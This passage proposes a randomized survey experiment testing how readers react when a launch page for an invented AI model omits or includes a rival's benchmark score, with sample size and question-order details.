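An experiment would avoid this problem and needn't be expensive. Researchers could write a launch page for an invented model and randomly show each person one of three versions: one with no rival, one with a well-known rival 3 points behind, and one with the same rival 3 points ahead. They would ask everyone whether they would try the new model, and ask those who saw no rival to guess the rival's score. About 390 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between 50% and 60% willing to try it.

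The guesses would show how trusting readers are. People in the first group would be treating the rival's absence as neutral if they typically put it level with the new model, and as bad news about the new model if they put it well ahead. The researchers would have to ask last whether anyone had noticed the missing rival, since asking earlier would point out the omission.
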